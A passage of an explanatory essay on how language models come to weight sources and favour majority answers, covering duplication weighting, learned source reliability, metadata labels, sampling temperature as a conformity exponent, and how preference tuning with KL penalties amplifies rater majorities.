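A text with 5,000 copies outweighs one with 50 copies by 100 to 1 in the raw corpus and by 2 to 1 in K2-V2. This is equivalent to raising the number of copies to a power of about 0.15. At low copy counts the scheme has the opposite effect, giving a text with two copies more weight than it would have in the raw corpus.

Giving more weight to documents that appear in multiple copies is the closest method to prestige bias among those used in recent open corpora, because it favours texts that other people chose to copy. The developers call duplication only an indirect sign of quality, and they chose the weights by rule of thumb and small experiments. Roughly 65% of the English web text in the resulting mix came from documents with more than one copy.

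### How prediction can teach a model to weight sources

Developers set all these weights, because pretraining itself counts every token equally. But a model can learn that some sources are more reliable than others, because doing so can improve its predictions.

Suppose two websites list the usual word for a soft drink in each town. Other pages agree with site A about 90% of towns and with site B about 60%, and the two sites make their errors independently. The sites disagree about a new town, where the only possible words are "soda" and "pop". If A says "soda", the odds that other pages about the town will say "soda" are

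(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6) = 6.

A model that predicts those pages therefore minimizes its loss by giving "soda" a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. The loss contains no term for reputation, so the model weights A more than B based only on how often each site agrees with the rest of the corpus.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether such experience changes how a model learns from new text. The experiment used a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters and invented aliases for famous people. In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model saw definitions, such as "xyz" means Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers about each alias. Every definition began with one of two meaningless strings of letters, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that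 didn't.

In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases with the same two strings, but without any questions. When the researchers then asked about these aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. Because the strings were random, the model could only have learned which string was reliable during the first stage.

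The model's learned trust in a string could matter more than whether a definition was true. In one variation, definitions with the reliable string were true 95% of the time, and those with the unreliable string were false 95% of the time. When tested on the names behind aliases from the first stage, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable string than on true definitions with the unreliable one. When definitions with either string were true half the time, the model treated the two strings alike.

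The calculation about the two websites does not fully explain these results, because it shows why a model should use a source's record when predicting related text, and the second stage contained no related text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage left the model in a state where learning a reliable definition also improved its answers to related questions. They found, in support, that definitions and their related questions pushed the model's parameters in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable string. They also suggest that the model may have learned to retrieve facts stored in one way more readily than facts stored in another. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a higher-level description, in which the model infers which source is reliable from facts scattered across its training data.

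On the test that asked for names, definitions with a string that was new to the model worked better than definitions with the reliable string. The model may have learned to discount definitions with the unreliable string more than to favour those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain the result, and they used only artificial data.

### Agreement with the majority as a source of trust

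The calculation also predicts that a model should favour sources that agree with the rest of the corpus. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Formality is Favored* with invented biographies of 1,000 people, each with two conflicting sets of facts written in different styles. After fine-tuning on both, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style version 64% of the time, and than the social-media version 61% of the time. It also favoured correct spelling over poor spelling about 60% of the time.

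The researchers then added neutral biographies that supported one version or the other. When newspapers and novels received equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine out of ten neutral biographies supported the novels, the preference reversed, including for people with no supporting text. The same method created preferences between invented newspapers, and even between issues of one publication numbered above and below 1,000.

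This form of source weighting combines prestige bias with conformity bias. On any single question, the model may give the answer of a source it treats as reliable over a more common answer, as in prestige bias. But it treats that source as reliable because the source agrees with the majority on other questions. A source that regularly corrects a popular mistake would therefore look unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a widespread conspiracy theory could likewise make the sources that repeat it seem reliable.

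### What source labels add

A model can learn to give some sources more weight than others only if it can tell them apart. Developers usually strip web addresses from pages before training, so the model has to infer the source from the style of the text. Several groups have tested training with the addresses left in.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies. One eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, whose subjects each appeared 100 times during training. The rest was junk drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. The junk reduced the number of useful facts stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful text alone. Adding the same special token to the start of every useful biography shrank that reduction to a factor of 2. With the token and 300 appearances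 per person, the junk caused no reduction.

In this experiment, text counted as useful if its facts were repeated, regardless of its truth or quality. The token marked this text, and learning its facts reduced the loss on later examples. Junk text about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did not harm learning of the useful facts. Like the experiment with aliases, this one shows that a label can guide learning without any outside reputation.

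Gao and colleagues tested real labels by putting each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They left the labels out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. The model didn't have to predict the labels. After 160 billion tokens, its average score on ten tests was 56.7, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

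Gao and colleagues then replaced each domain name with a random string, and the average was still 56.7. The model could still learn what each site's pages were like, but it could no longer use what other pages said about Wikipedia or the BBC by name. Fame therefore wasn't necessary for the improvement. Short descriptions of each page's topic worked almost as well, at 56.6, which suggests that the labels help by grouping similar pages. They could not determine whether the model also gave more weight to the better groups.

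Labels can also steer the finished model. On a test of common sense, the model trained with domain names scored 54.7% with no address in the prompt, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Filtering out 4chan would have removed its habits from the corpus, whereas a model trained with labels can learn those habits and keep them separate.

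In later experiments, the benefit depended on the label and the test. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Full web addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt contained five worked examples, but only to 46.9 when it contained none. Rounded quality scores didn't help. The researchers also failed to reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' two-stage method, possibly because they used different data and tests.

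In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues found that labeling text with a fine-grained quality score helped where a rounded version of the score had not. A model trained with the finer score needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. This suggests that models don't simply defer to text marked as high quality, since the rounded score should then have been enough. The researchers attribute the difference to the extra information in detailed labels. A web address, for instance, often ends with a brief summary of the page. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial grammars, that training with labels made models worse at interpreting short prompts but better at tasks with long ones. A model that has relied on labels may learn less about identifying a source from a few words.

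Developers have begun to train large models on labelled text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting labels for content type, language, domain and source before each training example. *KoCo* (2026) reports that labels describing where a text belongs in a wider body of knowledge improved scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

*MAPLE* (2026), the study most relevant to the soft-drink example, examined questions whose correct answer depends on the country. Labelling news articles with their source during pretraining gave a modest but consistent improvement. Web addresses were probably the most informative part of the labels, since they often contain a country code. With such labels, a model could learn that "soda" is usual on one region's sites and "pop" on another's, without treating either region as the better authority.

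### Whether models defer to status

A model trained to predict text can learn that a source helps predict other text without deferring to the source's status. It may still learn from human writing that a large readership or an official title is a sign of reliability.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) looked for such effects in 13 open models. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, attributed each fact to an invented source, and measured how the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the models favored both governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

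All 13 models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. This is the most direct evidence of a prestige cue, because the sources were fictional and the models could not have learned their track records. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. The developers had already tuned the models to follow instructions, so the preferences may not come from pretraining alone.

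Repetition influenced the models more than the status of the source did. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting claims from one government source and from social media users. When two users' identical claims appeared in separate tables, every model came to prefer the users' claim, and the average preference shifted by 34 percentage points. When one table named both users as its source, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's claim. When the same user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30 points. The models' preferences therefore depended mostly on how many times a claim appeared rather than how many people made it.

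Models respond to direct statements about reliability, but not always sensibly. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source and varied the source's accuracy as stated in the prompt. Gemma, an open model from Google, adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the stated accuracy was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. Claude's rates were 2.6% and 20.3%. Following a source that is usually right can be reasonable, even if it is wrong on the question at hand.

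Following a source that is never right is harder to defend. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, answered multiple-choice questions after seeing another predictor's choice. Both moved substantially towards that choice even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 25%, the level of chance, or as 0%. A sensible reader would ignore a predictor with 25% accuracy and rule out the answer of one with 0%. Chellappoo would not attribute this kind of copying to ordinary reasoning, but the predictor had no prestige, and mentioning an answer was enough to make the models more likely to choose it.

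## How sampling temperature acts as a conformity exponent

Whatever text developers choose, a model's output also depends on how a program draws words from the model's probabilities. The program divides the model's score for each token, s_i, by the temperature, T, before converting the scores into probabilities. This replaces exp(s_i) with exp(s_i/T), which is exp(s_i) raised to the power 1/T. Since the model's own probability p_i is proportional to exp(s_i), the program draws token i with probability

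q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_k p_k^(1/T),

the form in which *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines temperature. This is the conformist rule of Nakahashi and colleagues with a = 1/T, except that p_i is now a model's probability instead of a share of residents. For a model that matches the soft-drink town's frequencies, the results are as follows.

| Temperature | Conformity exponent | soda | pop | coke |
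|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

Whoever runs the model chooses T after training, without changing the learned weights. The same model can therefore write "coke" in a fifth of its replies at one temperature and almost never at a lower one. Researchers need the model's probabilities at T = 1 to find out whether training itself has made it conformist.

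*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* shows that even an exponent of 1.1, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.91, eventually spreads the most common trait to the whole population. When each model in a chain learns from the previous model's output, the exponents multiply. At the temperature of 0.8 that Guo, Wu and Yiu used, each generation has an exponent of 1.25. If each model exactly matched the frequencies in its training text, ten generations would have a combined exponent of about 9.3, raising "soda" from 50% to 99%.

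### Greedy decoding and top-p sampling

As T approaches zero, the exponent grows without limit and the program always picks the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*. The most common variant doesn't need a majority, so a word with a 10% share is picked every time if no other word has more than 9%.

*Top-p sampling* deletes rare variants. It keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold p, removes the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With p = 0.8, "soda" rises to 62.5%, "pop" rises to 37.5% and "coke" disappears. With p = 0.9, all three words remain. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of tokens, and min-p sampling keeps those with at least a set fraction of the most probable token's probability.

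These cutoffs favour common words by removing rare ones, whereas a conformity exponent changes the odds between words. Top-p leaves the odds of "soda" against "pop" at 5 to 3, so the slope among the words it keeps is still 1. The effect is like that of a newcomer who copies words in proportion to how often they hear them but never notices the rarest ones.

### How a model can outplay the people it learned from

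The jury argument for conformity implies that a low temperature should help when people make different mistakes. Suppose 30% of chess players find the best move in some position, and the others split evenly among seven blunders. A model that matches these frequencies at T = 1 plays the best move 30% of the time at that temperature, 56% of the time at T = 0.5, and every time with greedy decoding.

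Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that, in a simplified setting where every expert contributes equally to the data for each situation, a model needs some sharpening of this kind to outperform the best expert. A model that matches the combined data does as well, on average, as an expert picked at random, so it can't do better than the best one.

The researchers tested the idea by training small models, with 50 million parameters, on Lichess chess games. Each model's training data included only games between players rated below a limit of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The data contained moves and results, but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. They then rated each model over 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

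At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of roughly 1,500. They surpassed their training players only at low temperatures. The improvement came mostly from a few important positions. For the model with the lowest limit, near-greedy play raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average and by more than 5 points in some positions. That model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time with near-greedy play, compared with 22.6% at T = 1.

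The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player who makes random errors. In support, they found that moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. This is modest evidence that diversity matters, because it comes from three overlapping datasets and covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times, mainly in openings and endgames.

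Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, controlled the errors directly by simulating experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and held an independently chosen false belief about each of the rest. After training on the writing of 100 such experts, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but at T = 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

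Low temperatures also help language models solve mathematics problems, although the gain depends on earlier training. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) lowered T from 1 to 0.25 on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose by 19.9 and 13.0 percentage points for two base models, but by 0.6 points for a model tuned to follow instructions and not at all for one trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The output distributions of the tuned models were probably sharp enough already.

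### When most people make the same mistake

The benefit disappears if players tend to make the same mistake. Suppose the 70% who miss the best move all choose the same blunder. Lowering the temperature then makes the model blunder more often. It still plays the best move 30% of the time at T = 1, but only 16% of the time at T = 0.5 and never with greedy decoding.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general result for voters who choose between a right and a wrong answer and share some influences, such as the same training. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that these influences make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If a common misconception does this on a tenth of questions, the majority will still be wrong on about a tenth of them, however many voters are added.

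Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Although this vote was across models rather than across samples from one model, low temperature would fail for the same reason if a misconception were common in a model's training data.

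Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do well when non-experts share misconceptions, if experts write more about the subjects they know. With enough experts, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew only a tenth of the facts. The experts' choice of subjects makes the right answer more frequent in the corpus before training, as a filter or a prestige bias would.

Low temperature can also discard correct minority answers. On 60 hard competition problems, lowering T to 0.25 raised a 14-billion-parameter base model's accuracy per attempt from 8.8% to 12.9%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts fell from 25% to 20%, a difference of three problems.

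### Single tokens and whole answers

Temperature matches the conformity formula exactly for one token, but most answers have many tokens. The program sharpens and rescales the probabilities for each token in turn, which is different from raising the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescaling once.

Suppose a model answers a question about soft drinks with "Soda" 40% of the time. The rest of the time it says the word is "pop", in one of three wordings with a probability of 20% each: "It's pop", "It's called pop" or "It's usually pop". The program first chooses between "Soda" and "It's", and then, after "It's", among the three continuations.

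| Sampling rule | "soda" answers | "pop" answers |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 40% | 60% |
| T = 0.5, token by token | 31% | 69% |
| Exponent of 2 on whole answers | 57% | 43% |

At T = 0.5, squaring the probabilities at the first choice gives "soda" a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and "pop" a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so "pop" gains share. If whole answers are squared instead, "soda" overtakes "pop" by 0.4² = 0.16 to 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, because the probability of "pop" is split among three wordings of the same idea.

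Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give the general rule. If p(x, y) is the probability of first token x followed by continuation y, the weight of x is

- (Σ_y p(x, y))^a with temperature 1/a
- Σ_y p(x, y)^a with an exponent of a on whole answers.

Temperature therefore favours a first token with many moderately likely continuations, while applying the exponent to whole answers favours a first token that leads to a single very likely answer.

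Temperature can also split the vote between wordings of the same answer. If the three wordings were "Pop", "It's pop" and "Usually pop", they would begin with different words, so T = 0.5 would also give "soda" 57%. Greedy decoding would always answer "Soda", although the three "pop" wordings have a combined probability of 60%. To apply conformity to ideas instead of wordings, a program would have to draw many answers, group them by meaning and compare the sizes of the groups.

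Researchers disagree about whether sharpening whole answers improves reasoning more than low temperature does. Exact sharpening is infeasible because it involves every possible answer, so Karan and Du used an approximation that repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep likelier versions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 49.6% of MATH500 problems with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with their method. Low temperature achieved about three quarters of their method's gain, and their method generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

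Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that power sampling methods work by searching for likely answers and don't come close to the intended distribution with a realistic amount of compute. When they trained models to match that distribution more closely, the gains over low temperature were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. Potraghloo and colleagues used a different training method and got a clearer result with the mathematics model that had gained nothing from a lower temperature. Its accuracy at T = 1 rose by 4.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 7.9).

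They also measured how much such training sharpens the model's own distribution, by fitting the slope of the trained model's log-probabilities against the original model's. Training towards an exponent of 4 produced a slope of about 2.0 on the trained model's own answers, but only 1.2 on answers written by the original model. A conformity exponent can therefore come from training as well as from the temperature setting, and its value can depend on the text used to measure it.

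### Whether raising the temperature restores variety

In principle, a user can reverse a conformity exponent by changing the temperature. If training had sharpened the town's frequencies with an exponent of 2, sampling at T = 2 would restore them exactly. A shift toward one word is harder to undo this way. The filter that favoured "soda" pages left "soda", "pop" and "coke" in the ratio 10:3:2. A temperature of about 2.4 would return the odds of "soda" against "pop" to 5:3, but it would also shrink the odds of "pop" against "coke" from 3:2 to about 6:5.

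Skobelev and colleagues proved that temperature applied to whole answers never changes their ranking or adds an answer that had zero probability. If a model wrongly ranks "coke" above "soda", no temperature can correct the ranking.

A more practical problem is that a vocabulary contains far more unsuitable tokens than suitable ones. Suppose that at T = 1 the three drink words hold 99.9% of the probability and 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. The unsuitable tokens' combined probability rises to about 2% at T = 1.2, 25% at T = 1.5 and 85% at T = 2. The share of "coke" among the drink words rises only from 20% at T = 1 to 26% at T = 2.

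Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this trade-off across 14 models. Cutoffs such as top-p remove some unsuitable tokens, but they found suitable and unsuitable tokens mixed far down the rankings. They compared how much variety each method could reach while keeping at least 80% of outputs valid. Top-k scored 0.33, min-p 0.29, and top-p 0.25, which was the same as no cutoff. Allowing only valid tokens in the first two steps raised the score to 0.40, although all these averages had wide margins.

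On an easier task, naming a random US state, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, achieved full validity and full variety when the cutoff was set to the exact number of valid tokens. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues define full variety as giving every valid answer the same probability, so a model that reproduced the soft-drink town's frequencies would not meet that definition.

Longer outputs make the trade-off worse because errors accumulate. If each token has a 98% chance of being suitable, a 200-token text has less than a 2% chance of containing only suitable tokens.

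*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that OLMo, an open model, needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the variety of its training text. At that setting, less of its output resembled real continuations, and another language model scored the text as less plausible. Cao, Valiant and Liang had found that base models became too unpredictable in long texts, but they measured uncertainty about individual tokens. A text can be unpredictable word by word without expressing many different ideas.

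Changing the prompt or the reasoning process may add variety at a lower temperature. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that having a model think in a mixture of languages at T = 1 gave about as much variety as thinking in English at T = 2.

Temperature had little effect on the spread of models' answers in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which used models to predict people's answers to the World Values Survey. The researchers drew 10,000 answers from each of two models tuned with direct preference optimisation, at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, and the measure of spread changed by at most 0.03. Sampling at T = 1 uses a model's own probabilities, so low temperature had not caused the narrow spread. The researchers did not test whether a temperature above 1 would widen it.

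## Whether preference tuning favours the majority

Preference tuning changes a model's probabilities, unlike temperature, which only changes how a program uses them. It can favour a majority in two senses, by favouring either the outputs that most raters prefer or those that were already most common in the corpus. It can also narrow the range of a model's outputs without favouring either kind, if some outputs earn slightly higher rewards than others.

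### How ratings change a model

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) divides the standard procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), into three steps. Raters compare pairs of outputs. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives each output y a score, r(y). They then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

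The reward model usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a rater prefers y to y′ with probability

exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))].

Developers fit the reward model's scores by minimising the log loss on the raters' choices. As in next-token prediction, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed frequencies, so this step does not exaggerate the majority's preference. If 80% of raters prefer "soda" to "coke", the best reward model scores "soda" higher by log 4, or about 1.39, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 80%.

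Any exaggeration comes from the last step. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to output y, and π(y) the probability after tuning. Developers maximise

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

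where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)].

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is lowest when π = π*. Since Z does not depend on π, the optimum is π*. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular alternative that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

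*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, 2022) argues that RL tuning with a KL penalty approximates a target distribution more than it searches for the best output. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, and the rewards act as evidence that updates them.

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another cancels Z, so

log[π*(i)/π*(j)] = log[π_ref(i)/π_ref(j)] + [r(i) − r(j)]/β.

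For any fixed set of rewards, this is a shift with a slope of 1, as in content bias. Suppose the starting model gives "soda", "pop" and "coke" probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and "coke" gets 0.1 more reward than the other two. With β = 0.1, the optimum is 37%, 22% and 40%, so the rarest word becomes the most common. With β = 0.01, "coke" rises to 99.98%. Preference tuning favours a majority only if the rewards depend on how many raters or writers chose each word.

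*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum, notes that it gives some probability to every output that had any before, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true only if mode collapse means that the other outputs disappear completely. With β = 0.01, "soda" and "pop" keep some probability in the example, but a user would see one of them about once in 5,500 answers.

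### Amplifying a majority of raters

Rewards do depend on how many people chose an output when raters disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers y to y′. The best reward model then makes exp(r(y)) proportional to p and exp(r(y′)) proportional to 1 − p. Substituting this into the optimum gives the result that Slocum and colleagues prove:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β).

If the starting model finds the two outputs equally likely, the odds after tuning are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. For an output with 80% support and β = 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the model produces that output 99.9999% of the time. Even with 55% support, the model would produce it 88% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent between 10 and 100.

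The result extends to more than two outputs if raters choose among them in proportion to exp(r(y)). In that case, p is the share of raters whose favourite is y. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which four policies receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the vote. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that favours none of the policies, the tuned model would choose the leading one 99.996% of the time.

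This is the conformist formula of Nakahashi and colleagues with an exponent of 1/β, but the shares are those of raters rather than of the corpus. Suppose 60% of raters favour "coke", 20% favour "soda" and 20% favour "pop". If the model starts with "soda" at 50%, "pop" at 30% and "coke" at 20%, tuning it with β = 0.1 would raise "coke" to 99.99%. This is extreme conformity to the raters' votes, but a large shift towards the rarest word in the corpus. The odds of "soda" against "pop" would still be 5 to 3.

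The exponent also magnifies weak preferences. Slocum and colleagues suggest that a tuned model would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people hardly cared which it used, but this depends on β. If the model starts out equally likely to use either synonym, a 52% preference for one raises its share of the output to only 69% at β = 0.1, but to 99.97% at β = 0.01. An exact tie leaves the starting odds unchanged.

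#### Separating variety from closeness to the starting model

The remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, *Soft Preference Learning*, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One part rewards entropy, which keeps the output varied. The other rewards text that the starting model finds likely, which keeps the output fluent. Ordinary tuning gives both parts the weight β. If the entropy part instead has its own weight, λ, the optimum is

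π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/λ) · p^(1/λ).

Setting λ = 1 removes the exponent on the raters' shares, so a policy with 20% support keeps its 20% if the starting model favours none of the options. But it also weakens the starting model's influence. With β = 0.1, the three drink words would have probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32% before applying the raters' preferences. The same flattening would raise the probability of nonsense that was very unlikely under the starting model.

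Slocum and colleagues tested the method by tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on a dataset of human preferences. They compared it with DPO at various temperatures, using three measures of variety and three of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality for all nine pairs of measures. On the hardest questions in a school mathematics set, it beat standard DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, but standard DPO did best on the easy and medium questions.

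The best results came from values of λ between β and 1, not from fully proportional representation. Slocum and colleagues suggest that exaggerating the majority somewhat is useful because it removes noise. In the human preference data, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, apparently often by chance. If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes, each rater would pick the better answer about 75% of the time, and a model tuned with β = 0.1 would pick it more than 99.99% of the time. This is the same reasoning as the jury argument for conformity. But if the disagreement came from differences in taste, the same β would make the model almost never pick the answer the minority prefers.

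The evidence for this effect is mainly mathematical. The proof assumes that the reward model reproduces the votes exactly and that training reaches the optimum, but developers may stop training before then. The experiments show that adding a separate entropy term restores variety, but it would probably do so whatever had caused the loss of variety. They did not compare how often a model gave each answer with the share of raters who preferred it.

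### Amplifying a majority of the corpus

For preference tuning to favour what was common in the corpus, raters or the reward model have to favour it too. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes that raters do, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. The paper calls this *typicality bias* and represents it by splitting the reward into two main parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y).

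Here r_true is the real quality of an output and α is the strength of the bias. The paper's full version adds a noise term that cancels in the result. The base model's log-probability serves as the measure of typicality, since pretraining fits it to the corpus. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

When several outputs are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. Tuning then raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ and rescales them, like sampling at a temperature of 1/γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Unlike the effect of a rater majority, this changes the slope relative to the corpus, so it is conformity in the strict sense.

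The researchers tested the hypothesis on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompts with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether people had rated the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the base version of GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. When the more typical answer was one standard deviation more typical than the other, the odds that it was rated more helpful rose by 42% to 47%. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

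With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. If the three drink words were equally good, tuning would change their probabilities from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 97%, 3% and 0.2%.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism but not its likely size, because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole output. For an answer of n tokens, the average is the total divided by n, so the α in the formula should be n times smaller than their estimate. For answers of 100 tokens, γ would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the three shares would change only slightly, to 51%, 30% and 19%. A γ of 6.7 would apply to one-token answers, if raters were as biased about single words as about whole answers.

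Even so, a small exponent can matter for long texts, because their probabilities differ widely. Suppose one 100-token answer has an average log-probability per token 0.5 higher than another equally good one. With the same α and β, typicality bias would multiply the base model's odds in favour of the first answer by about 17.

It is also unclear how much of α is a preference for typical text as such. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and the base model may assign that one a higher probability. Raters would then be rewarding quality that happens to be common. These data can't easily separate content bias from conformity, as with the soft-drink words whose appeal matched their frequency.

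The researchers also tested five smaller base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four more preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood in 52% to 62% of pairs, against 50% by chance. The rate was lowest, at 52% to 56%, for a set of human comparisons of summaries. These pairs were not matched for correctness, so better answers may account for part of the difference from chance.

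*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found a related pattern in reward models. Ten models scored single tokens as answers to questions about the "best", "greatest" and "worst" thing. More frequent English words scored significantly higher in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are generally more common, but the pattern remained after controlling for sentiment, and became stronger for "worst".

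The researchers suspect that the preference comes from the base models that reward models are built on. If so, preference tuning could favour common words even if raters had no typicality bias. Like the soft-drink example, these results concern single words, but the researchers measured each word's frequency in English as a whole, so the results do not show that a reward model prefers the usual word for a soft drink to the alternatives in a particular context.

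#### Asking for a distribution

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after the remedy it proposes, which needs no further training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, a user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. The reasoning is that a fully collapsed model gives only the most likely response to each prompt. If the prompt asks for one joke, that response is a single joke. If it asks for a list without probabilities, the response is at best a set of equally weighted jokes. If it asks for a list with probabilities, the response could be a good approximation of the base model's distribution.

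In creative writing tasks, this prompt increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly. The result suggests that tuned models can still list many options they rarely choose when asked for one. It is not evidence that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because the prompt should also help a model whose outputs narrowed for another reason.

### Narrowing from small differences in reward

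A model's outputs can also become less varied without any conformity or typicality bias. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) analyses the optimum for given rewards, whatever their source.

If two outputs earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps their relative odds the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. A checker that accepts "soda", "pop" and "coke" equally would therefore leave them at their starting ratio of 5:3:2, and only wrong answers would lose probability. This explains why a rare correct answer stays rare, but the training does not raise the odds of a common correct answer over a rare one.

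If two outputs have different rewards, the odds of producing one over the other grow exponentially with the gap. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴³. Almost any imperfection in a reward model could then cause the trained model to concentrate on one of many good outputs.

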